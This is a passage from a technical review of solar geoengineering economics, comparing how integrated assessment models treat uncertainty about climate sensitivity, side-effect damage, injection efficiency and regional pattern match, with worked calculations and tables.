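These shifts are small compared with the earlier range of 9% to 91%, which came from making the best guess of side-effect damage ten times larger or smaller. Widening the range of sensitivity around 3 °C would raise the optimal amount to 91% only if the standard deviation were 9 °C, a belief no climate scientist holds. Uncertainty about the cooling's effectiveness would lower it to 9% only if the standard deviation of $e$ were three times its mean. Meier and Traeger describe models with known values as also highly sensitive to the assumed effectiveness of the cooling.

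Three changes of belief that are easy to confuse have different effects on the best share. With even odds on a sensitivity of 2 °C or 4 °C, the best share is 53%. Raising the best guess, to even odds on 3 °C or 5 °C, increases the share to 65%. Widening the range around the original best guess, to even odds on 1 °C or 5 °C, increases it to 59%. If the planner keeps the original odds but learns the true sensitivity before choosing, the best share is 31% at 2 °C and 64% at 4 °C.

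Learning the true climate sensitivity before choosing has by far the largest effect on the planner's dose, but on average it moves the dose in the opposite direction to uncertainty alone. With the 80/20 belief, the planner who learns first chooses 41% with probability 0.8 and 74% with probability 0.2, an average of 47%. That is below the 50% chosen when sensitivity is known to be 3 °C, while a planner who must choose without learning picks 53%. The share can't exceed 100%, so it rises more and more slowly as sensitivity increases, and the occasional high dose does not make up for the frequent lower one. With side-effect damage, the average after learning is 67%, well above the 50% chosen without learning.

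Solving a model many times, with a different known value each time, and then averaging the solutions does not give the best policy under uncertainty. Averaging may not even show correctly whether uncertainty raises or lowers the optimal amount. This affects how to interpret the best-known attempt to include uncertainty about solar geoengineering in DICE.

### Solar geoengineering and random parameters in DICE

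That attempt, *Solar Geoengineering, Uncertainty, and the Price of Carbon*, exists as a working paper (Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh 2015) and a journal article (Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh 2018). The two versions differ on the size of several effects and the direction of two. The journal article is the final version. The working paper describes the method and the parameter sweeps at length, and the numbers below come from it until the two versions are compared.

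Heutel and colleagues started from the 2007 version of DICE, which uses ten-year time steps. They let the planner choose the intensity of solar geoengineering as well as emission cuts. An intensity of zero means no geoengineering and an intensity of one cancels all of the greenhouse forcing. The planner may also go above one and cool the planet below its pre-industrial temperature.

They deliberately set the costs high. For deployment, they used estimates by the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, which imply a cost of about $125 billion, or 0.27% of world output in 2005, to cancel the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. More recent estimates, based on new aircraft designs, are as low as $8 billion. They set the cost of side effects at full intensity at 3% of output, above the 2.4% that was the highest figure in earlier studies using DICE. Both costs grow with the square of the intensity.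 They also attributed 80% of climate damage to temperature, 10% to carbon in the atmosphere and 10% to carbon in the upper ocean. Solar geoengineering can reduce only the damage from temperature.

In their model, the harm from injections depends on the share of forcing offset, whereas in the one-line model it depends on the amount offset in W/m². Offsetting all of the forcing therefore costs 3% of output whether greenhouse gases add 2 W/m² or 8 W/m². As the gases build up, injections could prevent more damage, but the harm from offsetting a given share stays the same, so the best share should rise over time instead of staying constant.

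In the base case, where every parameter is known, the optimal amount of solar geoengineering starts low, rises gradually to about half of full intensity, and declines towards zero after the planner has eliminated emissions. Warming since pre-industrial times stays below 2 °C. Carbon dioxide peaks at 1,600 parts per million, compared with 1,400 without geoengineering, because emission cuts are up to 25 percentage points lower and emissions reach zero five decades later. After 200 years, output net of all climate costs is about 1.5% higher than if the planner could only cut emissions.

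Heutel and colleagues then varied the inputs one at a time:

- A tenfold rise in deployment cost lowers the peak from about 50% to about 20%. It takes that much because the base cost is so small. Ten times 0.27% is nearly as much as the side effects.
- With very weak cooling per unit of intensity, the planner barely uses the technology. With very strong cooling, intensity jumps to 25% at once and is still growing after 500 years, and the temperature is back at its pre-industrial level within 200.
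- With a tenth of the side-effect damage, intensity eventually goes above 100%.
- A higher discount rate reduces and delays both solar geoengineering and emission cuts.
- If temperature accounts for only half of climate damage, the planner uses less solar geoengineering. The drop is larger when most of the other half comes from carbon in the air than when it comes from carbon in the ocean, because emission cuts work on the air more directly.

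When the costs and damages vary over hundredfold ranges, the planner chooses anything from almost no solar geoengineering to more than full offsetting, while emission cuts change much less.

**Random climate sensitivity.** For the first set of random runs, Heutel and colleagues solved the model for 1,000 values of climate sensitivity, drawn from a lognormal distribution cut off at 0.1 °C and 20 °C. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, so the value itself has a long tail on the high side. The logarithm had a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.55, which puts the median at 3 °C, the base-case value, and the mean at about 3.5 °C.

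The average policy over the 1,000 runs was almost the same as the policy for a known climate sensitivity of 3 °C, with very slightly less solar geoengineering and slightly weaker emission cuts. The amount of solar geoengineering varied widely across runs, but emission cuts and carbon dioxide concentration hardly varied. When Heutel and colleagues removed solar geoengineering from the model, the range of emission cuts became much wider. They conclude that solar geoengineering absorbs the uncertainty that would otherwise affect emission cuts, because it acts directly on forcing and the planner can adjust it quickly.

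That is a believable account of a planner who knows how sensitive the climate is, but it is less informative about one who doesn't. The planner in each of the 1,000 runs looks ahead using that run's own sensitivity, so the runs show what to do once the truth is known. In the one-line model, with the same distribution of sensitivities, informed planners choose an average share of 50%, and 90% of them choose between 14% and 86%. A planner who had to choose one dose before knowing the sensitivity would pick about 65%. Some of that increase comes from the mean sensitivity being 3.5 °C, since a known sensitivity of 3.5 °C would give 58%. The close match between the average run and the base case therefore does not show that uncertainty about sensitivity is unimportant.

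The same caveat applies more strongly to a further test. Because climate scientists disagree about the shape of the distribution, Heutel and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine lognormal distributions, drawing 1,000 values from each, and reported that the best policy barely changed. But for each distribution they plotted the median policy. If a more sensitive climate always calls for a higher dose, the median policy is the policy for the median sensitivity, so widening a distribution around its median could not change it. The width could still matter to a planner who had to decide without knowing the sensitivity. The test does show that moderate changes in the median have little effect.

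In the second set of runs, the harm from side effects at full intensity followed another lognormal distribution, with a mean of 3% of output and a scale parameter of 1. The planner faced a new, independent value in every ten-year period, so observation could never narrow the range. Heutel and colleagues treat this harm as random, and climate sensitivity as fixed but unknown.

Solar geoengineering could now peak anywhere from 10% to 150% of full intensity, and the temperature anywhere from 0.5 °C to 2.5 °C above its pre-industrial level. Emission cuts again varied far less. On average, the planner used more solar geoengineering and cut emissions less than in the base case. Heutel and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and attribute it to the speed of the technology, which the planner uses heavily whenever the damage is low. They got the same result with other variances, with a normal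 distribution, and with damage that was unknown but fixed.

In the one-line model, uncertainty also raises the average share that informed planners choose. With a lognormal distribution of this width, that share rises from 50% to 60%, because about 70% of the draws lie below the mean. An uninformed planner who cared only about average output would stay at exactly 50%, so here too the increase comes from being able to react.

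**Solar geoengineering as insurance.** Some people would keep solar geoengineering in reserve for an emergency. To model this, Heutel and colleagues barred the planner from using it until warming reached 2 °C, with sensitivity again random. In the run with a known sensitivity of 3 °C, the intensity of geoengineering jumped as soon as the rule allowed it, and emission cuts fell. Before that point, the planner cut emissions slightly more than in the unrestricted runs. In the least sensitive climates, warming never reached 2 °C, so the planner never used the technology. The rule is necessarily worse than free choice in the model, because the planner already weighs every cost and benefit the model includes, but Heutel and colleagues suggest it might be easier to agree on politically.

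### What changed in the journal version

The same three economists later wrote *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* with David Kelly (Kelly, Heutel and colleagues, 2021). That paper puts the peak in the journal article at an intensity of about 0.32.

| Result | Working paper, 2015 | Journal article, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak intensity of solar geoengineering | about 0.5 | about 0.32 |
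| Largest reduction in emission cuts | 25 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Largest loss from ignoring solar geoengineering | 1.5% of output | 4% of output |
| Effect of uncertain climate sensitivity | Slightly less solar geoengineering, slightly weaker emission cuts | More of both |
| Effect of uncertain side-effect damage | More solar geoengineering | Less solar geoengineering |

The carbon price also falls by less in the journal article than in the working paper. Solar geoengineering displaces about a third as much emission cutting in the article, but the cost of ignoring it is more than twice as high.

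The reversed signs matter more for the present question, and the working paper's results on them were already mixed. In its small theoretical model, a planner divides capital between production, emission cuts and solar geoengineering. Uncertainty about climate damage raises the use of both remedies in this model, as long as neither makes the other much less useful. In the simulations, average use of both was slightly lower, yet Heutel and colleagues presented this as agreeing with the theory. Uncertainty about solar geoengineering itself had an ambiguous effect in the theoretical model. It makes additional use of the technology less attractive, but it also raises expected damage overall, which can favor using more.

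The working paper's results have the same signs as the one-line model's results for planners who know the truth, who on average use slightly less when sensitivity varies and more when side-effect damage varies. The journal article's increase under uncertain sensitivity matches the model's result for a planner who must choose before learning the truth, and who moves from 50% to 53%. For side-effect damage, the model gives that planner no change, so the reduction in the journal article must come from something the model leaves out. Risk aversion is the obvious candidate, because heavy injections would then do the most harm in the cases where the world was least able to bear it.

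## Uncertainty about climate sensitivity

A planner has to decide on emission cuts decades before anyone knows how sensitive the climate is, and the cuts take decades more to noticeably affect the temperature. Solar geoengineering cools the planet within about a year, so the planner can wait to see how much the planet warms before deciding how much to use. This is the insurance argument for keeping the technology available, using little of it if sensitivity turns out to be low and a lot if it turns out to be high.

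Insurance against high climate sensitivity is worth having because high sensitivity would do more harm than low sensitivity would prevent. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) point out in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* that the long upper tail of possible sensitivities widens this difference. *Risk implications of long-term global climate goals*, which summarizes the Japanese research project ICA-RUS, considers a world that meets the Paris emission goals but still passes 2 °C because sensitivity is high. People could accept the warming and adapt, cut emissions further, or use solar geoengineering. Further cuts might mean growing energy crops and burying their carbon, which could take up enough land to harm food supplies or ecosystems.

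### A model with two decisions

Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2012), in *Climate policy under uncertainty*, turned the argument into a model with two periods. In the first, the planner decides how far to reduce the carbon dioxide concentration in 2100 below the 685 parts per million expected without any policy. Then the planner learns the true climate sensitivity, and in the second period chooses the dose of solar geoengineering. In simplified notation, the planner solves

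$$\min_A\left\{kA^{2.8} + \tfrac12 \eta_C(685-A)^2 + E\left[\min_G\left(cG + \tfrac12\eta_T s^2(R_A-G)^2 + \tfrac12\eta_G G^2\right)\right]\right\}.$$

Here $A$ is the reduction in parts per million, $R_A$ is the greenhouse forcing that remains after it, $G$ is the forcing offset, and $s$ is the warming per W/m², as before. The terms outside the average are the cost of the cuts and the damage that carbon dioxide does directly, mostly to the oceans. The terms inside are the cost of the flights, the damage from the remaining warming, and the side effects. The second "min" is also inside the average, so the planner picks a different dose for each sensitivity, and the insurance argument depends on this. If the planner had to fix the dose in advance, the "min" would be outside.

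Moreno-Cruz and Keith took most of their numbers from the 2007 version of DICE. In their model, unchecked warming of 4.3 °C costs 3% of world output, and direct damage from carbon dioxide adds a tenth of that. Geoengineering flights cost 1% as much as emission cuts. They had no evidence on side effects, so they assumed that the harm from offsetting all of the forcing could be anywhere from zero to 1.5 times the 3% climate damage. They thought the top of that range might well be too high, since worldwide losses from ozone depletion have been estimated at only 0.03% of output.

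The analysis assumes a 90% chance that climate sensitivity is 2.6 °C and a 10% chance that it is 8.5 °C, which gives a mean of 3.2 °C. The higher value represents the long tail of high sensitivities that many climate scientists then thought possible.

If solar geoengineering has no side effects, having it available reduces the expected cost of climate change by about 85%, or 2% of world output. If using it to offset all warming does as much harm as unchecked warming, having it available still reduces the cost by about half. In the bad case, the planner keeps using it even when its harm is one and a half times the climate damage, a result Moreno-Cruz and Keith call counter-intuitive.

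The result is less surprising given that the 3% figure is the damage at average sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 8.5 °C, unchecked warming in this model reaches 11.5 °C and destroys 21% of output, so side effects costing 4.5% are worth accepting. Solving the equations gives an optimal offset of about 82% of the remaining forcing in that case, and about 30% if sensitivity is 2.6 °C. Because side effects are quadratic here too, the best dose is never zero, so its size is more informative than the finding that some geoengineering is optimal.

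### The same model with a narrower range

A 10% chance of 8.5 °C was defensible in 2012, when the IPCC would not exclude values well above 4.5 °C, but it is hard to defend given the newer very likely range of 2–5 °C. Replacing that belief with an 80% chance of 2.7 °C and a 20% chance of 5.2 °C keeps the mean at 3.2 °C and narrows the spread to roughly what the newer range implies.

The table shows the model's solutions for both beliefs and for a known sensitivity, assuming side effects as harmful as climate change. Under the original belief, the saving is 55%, or 90% without side effects. Both figures are slightly higher than the published ones, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than the exact levels.

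| Belief about sensitivity (mean 3.2 °C) | Expected cost without solar geoengineering | Cost if the planner fixes the dose in advance | Cost if the planner learns sensitivity first | Saving from solar geoengineering if the planner learns first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 °C for certain | 2.52% | 1.50% | 1.50% | 40% |
| 2.7 °C (80%) or 5.2 °C (20%) | 2.70% | 1.55% | 1.45% | 46% |
| 2.6 °C (90%) or 8.5 °C (10%) | 3.07% | 1.65% | 1.38% | 55% |

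Most of the saving remains under the narrower range, and even when the planner is certain of the sensitivity, because it comes from having a second, cheap way to reduce damage. The insurance value, which is the gain from choosing the dose late, is 0.27% of output under the original belief and 0.10% under the narrower one. In this model, the tail of the sensitivity distribution therefore matters little to the case for using some solar geoengineering but a good deal to the case for holding it in reserve.

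In a second experiment, Moreno-Cruz and Keith treat the harm from side effects as uncertain, with even odds that it is zero or equal to the climate damage. As in the one-line model, a planner who learns nothing more acts as if the harm were certain to be the average of the two values. Research may shift the odds towards either value, and the savings are larger if this happens before the planner decides on emission cuts than if it happens between that decision and the one on solar geoengineering. Average emission cuts hardly change either way.

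They report that even modest learning can reduce the total cost by around 10%. That seems high. With their parameters, removing all uncertainty saves about 18%, but evidence that moves the odds from even to three to one saves only about 4%. Still, saving 5% would be worth 0.05% of world output a year, or about $25 billion on their figures, when research on solar geoengineering was receiving less than $10 million. They add that nobody knows how much uncertainty a given research budget would remove.

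### When the insurance would pay, and for how long

The planner in this model learns the true sensitivity exactly when it is needed, but real knowledge arrives more slowly. Wagner and Zeckhauser noted in 2018 that the likely range had remained at 1.5–4.5 °C for more than thirty-five years, and it narrowed only in 2021. Slow learning weakens the insurance argument less than it seems to, because a planner could adjust the dose to the observed temperature without knowing the sensitivity. But the dose would lag behind the warming, and damage already under way, such as melting ice, might not reverse. Deployment would also make sensitivity harder to measure.

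Duration is a bigger problem for the comparison with insurance. In *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021), warming peaks at 3 °C on an overshoot pathway in a climate model with a sensitivity of 4 °C. Limiting it to 2 °C would take about 40 years of injections while the underlying warming grew and about 100 more while it declined. With a sensitivity at the bottom of the older IPCC range and rapid emissions cuts from 2020, warming never passes 1.5 °C and there is nothing to offset. Sensitivity therefore determines both whether the world would need the technology and how many generations would have to maintain it.

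*Cooling the planet on credit*, from the European Corporate Governance Institute, compares solar geoengineering to a put option, a contract that limits the holder's losses, but one whose use creates a growing liability. An ordinary insurer, by contrast, pays once. MacMartin, Ricke and Keith point out that lower total emissions would reduce the peak dose, and that removing carbon dioxide later would shorten the deployment. The two-period model includes none of this, as it ends in 2100 and has no sudden stops in deployment.

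### The price of keeping the option

Arino and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating option values of solar radiation management*, estimated the value of having solar geoengineering in reserve. In their integrated assessment model, deployment cannot begin before 2050, cooling cannot exceed 0.5 °C, and deployment goes ahead only if climate sensitivity turns out to be 4 °C. They assume that scientists will know the sensitivity by 2050.

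The model finds the cheapest way to keep warming under a fixed limit, without weighing climate damage against cost. Since the planner does not know the climate sensitivity before 2050, early emission cuts must be deep enough to keep the limit within reach if the sensitivity turns out to be 4 °C. The option of solar geoengineering allows shallower early cuts, and its value is the money this saves.

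If climate sensitivity is 3 °C, limiting long-run warming to 2.4 °C allows greenhouse gases equivalent to about 490 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If sensitivity is 4 °C, the same limit allows only about 425, roughly today's concentration of carbon dioxide alone. Half a degree of cooling from solar geoengineering raises that to about 465. The concentration limits in a model are looser because the oceans delay warming, but the high-sensitivity case still determines what everybody must do before 2050.

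Arino and colleagues estimate that the option of using solar geoengineering is worth $2.5 trillion to $5.9 trillion over 1990–2049 for a warming limit of 2.4 °C, the lowest their model could meet. This allows for side effects up to the highest level in the literature. They infer that the option would be worth more than $2.5 trillion for stricter limits.

These are large numbers for half a degree of cooling that may never happen, and they assume that the temperature limit is absolute and that solar geoengineering will certainly work if used. A planner who could accept 2.6 °C in the unlucky case would not pay trillions to avoid it. Ekholm and Korhonen (2016), in *Climate change mitigation strategy under an uncertain Solar Radiation Management possibility*, dropped the second assumption. In their scenarios for a 2 °C limit, the starting date and strength of the cooling are uncertain, and deployment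 might end prematurely. They found that the option then allows very little extra emission until the risk of termination can be ruled out. Under an absolute limit, early cuts must be enough even in the worst case. If solar geoengineering could fail, the planner must therefore cut almost as if the technology did not exist. I would expect the value of the option to shrink accordingly.

### Missing a temperature target or losing rainfall

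Roshan, Khabbazan and Held (2020), in *A Scheme for Jointly Trading-off Costs and Risks of Solar Radiation Management*, use cost-risk analysis, which lets the planner miss a temperature target but penalizes doing so. The method needs no estimate of climate damage. It maximizes welfare minus two penalties, one for the average number of degrees above 2 °C and one for rainfall over land outside an acceptable band. The band runs from the pre-industrial level to the level that 2 °C of greenhouse warming would bring, because they reason that anyone who accepted 2 °C of warming also accepted that much change in rainfall.

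Roshan and colleagues set the weights on the penalties so that a planner who could only cut emissions would choose a path with a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C, the political goal as the United Nations worded it in 2011. Their belief about climate sensitivity is a lognormal distribution with a median of about 2.6 °C and a mean of about 3 °C, and they represent it with 20 equally likely values from 1.01 to 7.17 °C.

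With emission cuts alone, climate policy and the remaining risk cost the equivalent of a 4.3% permanent loss of consumption. With solar geoengineering as well, the results depend on the penalties:

- If only temperature counts, the planner stays below 2 °C at all 20 sensitivities, which emission cuts cannot do, but rainfall over land falls below the band. Solar geoengineering almost completely replaces emission cuts.
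- If only rainfall counts, the reverse happens. Rainfall stays within the band and the temperature target fails for about 30% of the values.
- If both count equally, rainfall stays within the band and the temperature target holds in almost 90% of cases. The loss is at most 0.38%.

A simplified version of their model shows how the tail produces the first result. Let $Q$ be cumulative emissions and $F$ the forcing offset, which the planner fixes before learning the sensitivity $S$. Warming is $S(aQ-hF)$, where $a$ and $h$ are constants, so the target fails above a borderline sensitivity $S_g = 2/(aQ-hF)$. If each unit of offset costs $c$ and each expected degree of overshoot carries a penalty $\beta$, the planner adds cooling until

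$$c = \beta h\int_{S_g}^{\infty} S f(S)\,dS,$$

where $f$ is the belief about sensitivity. Only the part of the distribution above $S_g$ enters the right-hand side. When $c$ is tiny, the planner keeps cooling until almost no probability is left up there. For Roshan and colleagues the borderline lies above 7.17 °C, the highest value they tested, and the perfect record follows. About 2% of their distribution lies higher still.

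The lognormal distribution has a fatter upper tail than present evidence supports. It gives a 9% chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C and a 28% chance of one below 2 °C, whereas the IPCC's very likely range of 2–5 °C leaves at most a 10% chance for the two combined. A thinner upper tail would mean less risk for solar geoengineering to insure against.

The target matters at least as much. Requiring a 66% chance of meeting it means that emission cuts are just deep enough to hold warming to 2 °C if climate sensitivity is about 3.2 °C. The weight on overshoot is set so that cuts of that depth are worth their cost. Requiring a 90% chance would mean deeper cuts and a different weight. The target also treats warming below 2 °C as harmless, so this planner sees no benefit in cooling further, while a planner using DICE's damage function would continue. Someone who thinks 2 °C was a political compromise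 has little reason to accept the resulting balance between temperature and rainfall. Roshan and colleagues advise caution because they use global averages, and the main side effects appear only at the regional level.

### When sensitivity changes how well the cooling works

In all these models, the quality of the cooling does not depend on climate sensitivity. Ricke, Rowlands and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of stratospheric solar-radiation management as a function of climate sensitivity*, tested this assumption with 43 variants of a full climate model, HadCM3L, each with different but plausible physical settings. All the variants reproduced the warming of the past fifty years reasonably well, but their projections for 2050 differed widely. The researchers ran each variant ten times with no, low, medium and high solar geoengineering on a mid-range emissions path to 2080, for 1,720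 runs in total. They then compared temperature and rainfall in 23 land regions with conditions in 2000.

The amount of reflecting haze that brought regions closest to their old climates barely changed with sensitivity, because it had to cancel the same greenhouse forcing in every model variant. In the more sensitive variants, the best amount also differed less between regions, but it left them further from their old climates. In the standard variant, which warms by 2.1 °C between 2000 and 2050, two example regions could each return almost exactly to their old temperature and rainfall, though with different amounts of haze. In the most sensitive variant, which warms by 4.1 °C, neither could get closer than about one standard deviation of normal year-to-year variation, mostly because of extra drying.

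Compared with doing nothing, however, solar geoengineering achieved more in the sensitive variants. In variants with more than 3.5 °C of projected warming, it slowed regional temperature change by over 90% and rainfall change by over 50%. Both findings come from a single family of models with a uniform layer of haze, and injections spread more carefully across latitudes might dry some regions less.

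The one-line model can show what this does to the best dose. Suppose that a quarter of the side-effect damage at a sensitivity of 3 °C is really regional mismatch, and that mismatch damage grows with the square of sensitivity, as warming damage does. The best share becomes

$$\frac{G}{R} = \frac{a s^2}{a s^2 + m s^2 + b},$$

where $m$ is the mismatch damage and $b$ now covers only the other side effects. The share can now never pass 80%, however sensitive the climate, because mismatch and warming grow together. At 3 °C the best share is still 50%, but at 5 °C it is 66% instead of 74%. The loss at the best dose in that case rises from 2.2% of output to 2.9%.

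## Uncertainty about how well the cooling works

Injections could cool too little per tonne (low forcing efficiency) or cool regions in the wrong proportions (a poor pattern match). Evidence on forcing efficiency comes mostly from models of droplet growth, and evidence on the pattern match comes mostly from models of regional climate.

### Why each extra tonne cools less

The injection curve in Helwegen and colleagues' model comes from Niemeier and Timmreck (2015), in *What is the limit of climate engineering by stratospheric injection of SO2?* They simulated continuous injections of 1 to 100 million tonnes of sulphur a year, about 19 km above the equator. They fitted the results, from 2 W/m² at 10 million tonnes to 8.5 W/m² at 100 million, with

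$$F = 65\,\exp\left[-\left(\frac{2246}{I}\right)^{0.23}\right],$$

where $F$ is the forcing removed, in W/m², and $I$ is the injection rate in million tonnes of sulphur a year. Between 2 and 10 million tonnes, each extra million removes about 0.19 W/m². Between 50 and 100 million, it removes 0.05.

Clumping causes most of this decline. Small new droplets readily collide with large old ones and stick to them, so the added sulphur mostly enlarges existing droplets, which then reflect less per tonne and fall sooner. The haze also traps some of the heat that the Earth radiates. In Niemeier and Timmreck's model, this warming effect is about 0.1 W/m² per million tonnes and does not weaken as the dose rises. Holding forcing at its 2020 level until 2100 on a high-emissions path would require offsetting 5.5 W/m². Niemeier and Timmreck estimate that this would take about 45 million tonnes a year, equivalent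 to five to seven Pinatubo eruptions annually.

Helwegen and colleagues count only 74% of the forcing on this curve, because in climate models reducing sunlight by 1 W/m² cools the surface less than 1 W/m² of carbon dioxide forcing warms it. In their model, 10 million tonnes therefore offsets about 1.5 W/m² of greenhouse forcing.

### A ceiling, a curve or a straight line

Kleinschmitt, Boucher and Platt (2018), in *Sensitivity of the radiative forcing by stratospheric sulfur geoengineering*, ran a similar experiment with a different model and found a limit to how much forcing the sulphur could remove. The reduction was 1.9 W/m² at 20 million tonnes of sulphur a year and smaller at 50 million. Niemeier and Timmreck's curve gives 3.4 and 6 W/m² for the same amounts.

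The models differ mostly in how much heat the droplets trap. In Kleinschmitt and colleagues' model, 10 million tonnes reflects 4.6 W/m² of sunlight but traps 3.1 W/m² of heat, about three times as much as in Niemeier and Timmreck's. The net cooling is the small difference between the two. As the dose rises, reflection per tonne halves while trapping per tonne stays about the same, so net cooling per tonne shrinks and total cooling eventually falls. The trapped heat also warms the tropical stratosphere by up to 16 °C, which strengthens the barrier that keeps air in the tropics. The droplets crowd together there and grow still larger.

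There is good reason to doubt the ceiling. When Kleinschmitt and colleagues simulated the Pinatubo eruption with the same model, the stratosphere may have warmed about twice as much as satellites recorded, and they caution that effects of this heating could be weaker in reality. But Niemeier and Timmreck's 2015 curve came from a model with unrealistic stratospheric winds. In a later version with more realistic winds, heating slowed the spread of the droplets towards the poles, and large injections were less efficient than on the 2015 curve.

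Other results suggest that any ceiling is higher than 2 W/m². Kleinschmitt and colleagues note that a 2017 study with injections of up to 25 million tonnes found efficiencies close to Niemeier and Timmreck's. Helwegen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Simone Tilmes and others in which cooling was stronger and increased almost linearly with injections up to 25 million tonnes. It is reasonable to give most weight to a curve in which each added tonne cools less than the last, to give some weight to a ceiling, and to use the straight line only for moderate doses.

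In the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), modelling groups run identical experiments, and their models' estimates of the cooling from 5 million tonnes of sulphur a year differ by about 40% either way. If a planner gave even odds to 40% less and 40% more cooling than planned, the best share in the one-line model would fall from 50% to 46%, for the reason Brainard gave. Weisenstein, Visioni and colleagues (2022), in *An interactive stratospheric aerosol model intercomparison of solar geoengineering*, ran three GeoMIP models at 5 and 25 million tonnes to compare forms of injection. They could not easily separate the effect of the models' droplet schemes from that of their winds.

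The spread between models probably understates the uncertainty, because the models share a simplified treatment of mixing. They spread the gas at once through grid cells about 100 km wide, whereas aircraft would leave narrow, concentrated trails, as Reflective's *Microphysics box model intercomparison* explains. Conditions inside the trail determine how large the droplets become. Better modelling of droplet growth may also change the best estimate. *Higher efficacy of SO2 and accumulation mode-H2SO4 stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) reports more cooling per tonne in two models that simulate droplets in more detail.

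### What a ceiling does to the best amount

A planner who learns that each tonne of sulphur produces little cooling can still get more cooling by injecting more, but with more side effects. If there is a ceiling on the total cooling, adding sulphur can't raise it past that limit. The table compares low efficiency with a ceiling in the one-line model. Halving the efficiency doubles the tonnes needed for each W/m², which makes the side-effect damage at a given offset four times as large. The ceiling limits the offset to 1.9 W/m².

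| Case | Best share, efficiency as planned | Best share, half the efficiency | Largest share under a ceiling of 1.9 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Sensitivity 5 °C | 74% | 41% | 38% |
| A tenth of the side-effect damage | 91% | 71% | 38% |
| Greenhouse forcing of 8 W/m² instead of 5 | 50% | 20% | 24% |

At the central values, halving the efficiency reduces the best amount of geoengineering more than the ceiling does. But with halved efficiency, the best share still doubles or triples if the climate proves sensitive or the side effects prove mild. Under the ceiling, the share can't rise, and it shrinks as greenhouse gases build up.

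The ceiling therefore raises losses most when climate sensitivity is high, which is the case people want solar geoengineering to insure against. At a sensitivity of 3 °C, the ceiling raises the loss only from 1.5% of output to 1.6%, but at 5 °C the loss rises from 2.2% to 3.6%.

A planner would also stop short of the maximum cooling. In Kleinschmitt and colleagues' model, going from 1.5 to 1.9 W/m² takes as much sulphur as the first 1.5 W/m². Past the maximum, adding sulphur reduces the cooling, so a planner who responded to too little cooling by raising the dose would get even less.

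Solar geoengineering would still be useful if there were a low ceiling on its cooling. *Optimal Climate Policy in 3D* (Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith, 2021) limited the amount of solar geoengineering in a version of DICE that had to keep warming below 2 °C. Even small amounts sharply reduced the total cost of meeting the target, though they replaced little emission cutting or carbon removal. The target stopped being a constraint only when solar geoengineering could exceed 2.9 W/m². Helwegen and colleagues represent the possibility of very weak cooling only through a scenario in which the technology may never work. That scenario represents a ceiling poorly, since a ceiling of 1.9 W/m² would still allow enough cooling to offset most of the forcing that carbon dioxide exerts today.

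### Pattern match as an angle

Belaia and colleagues measure pattern match with an angle, an idea that Moreno-Cruz and others developed in 2012. The changes that greenhouse gases cause in each region form a vector with one dimension per region. The changes that solar geoengineering causes form a second vector, which is reversed because the aim is to undo the greenhouse changes. The angle $\theta$ between the two vectors is zero if the cooling is an exact mirror image of the warming.

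If regional responses are proportional to forcing, and damage grows with the square of each region's change, the fraction of climate damage that remains is

$$1 + g^2 - 2g\cos\theta,$$

where $g$ is the length of the geoengineering arrow relative to the greenhouse arrow. With equally strong responses per W/m², which Belaia and colleagues assume, $g$ is the share of forcing offset. The remaining damage is lowest at $g = \cos\theta$, where it equals $1-\cos^2\theta$.

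| Angle | Damage removed by offsetting all the forcing | Best share, ignoring side effects | Damage removed at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10° | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 30° | 73% | 87% | 75% |
| 45° | 41% | 71% | 50% |
| 60° | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Suppose that greenhouse gases warm the tropics by 2 °C and the high latitudes by 4 °C, and that a full dose of solar geoengineering cools them by 4 °C and 2 °C. The two regions count equally. The average temperature returns exactly to its old value, but the tropics are now 2 °C too cold and the high latitudes 2 °C too warm. The sum of the squared changes falls from $2^2+4^2=20$ to $2^2+2^2=8$, so the full dose removes 60% of the damage. The cosine of the angle is

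$$\cos\theta = \frac{2\times4+4\times2}{\sqrt{20}\times\sqrt{20}} = 0.8,$$

which makes the angle about 37°. The best dose is 80% of the full one. It leaves the tropics 1.2 °C too cold and the high latitudes 2.4 °C too warm, and removes 64% of the damage.

The same angle can also arise when any amount of solar geoengineering harms one region. Suppose greenhouse gases raise rainfall by 3% in one region and reduce it by 1% in another, and a full dose of solar geoengineering reduces it by 3% in the first and 1% in the second. The angle is again 37°, and the full dose again removes 60% of the summed damage. But every increase in the dose makes the second region drier, and the full dose leaves its rainfall twice as far from the original level as it would be without geoengineering. The angle combines gains and losses across regions, so we can't tell from it whether any region is worse off.

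### How the angle enters economic models

Belaia and colleagues multiply the warming damage in DICE by the fraction above, and add side-effect damage of 0.1% of world output for each W/m² offset. For a fixed greenhouse forcing $R$, the best share is then

$$g^* = \cos\theta - \frac{kR}{2D_0},$$

where $D_0$ is the damage from unchecked warming and $k$ is the side-effect damage per W/m². With their values and a forcing of 5 W/m², the last term is only 0.06. The best share is about 92% at an angle of 10° and 80% at 30°.

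In the full model, the peak dose changes much more, from 7.5 W/m² at 10° to 4 W/m² at 30°, partly because a planner with well-matched cooling also lets more greenhouse gas accumulate.

In this formula, the loss depends on the angle only through its cosine, so a planner who is uncertain about the angle should use the average cosine. With even odds on 15° or 45°, the best share is 77%, compared with 80% if the angle is known to be 30°. A planner who learns the angle first chooses 90% at 15° or 65% at 45°, which also averages 77%. A wider range of possible angles therefore lowers the best share slightly, and learning the angle first makes the share vary without changing its average.

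Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, fitted a lognormal distribution to angles from climate-model studies, deliberately making it wider and more pessimistic than the evidence justifies. They reduced it to five representative values, from 2° to 47°, with a median of 15°. At the best dose, solar geoengineering removes 99% of climate damage at 2° and 45% at 47°. In their version of DICE, a planner who learns the angle in 2050 offsets between 2 and 6 W/m² in 2100, depending on the angle.

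### The evidence behind the angles

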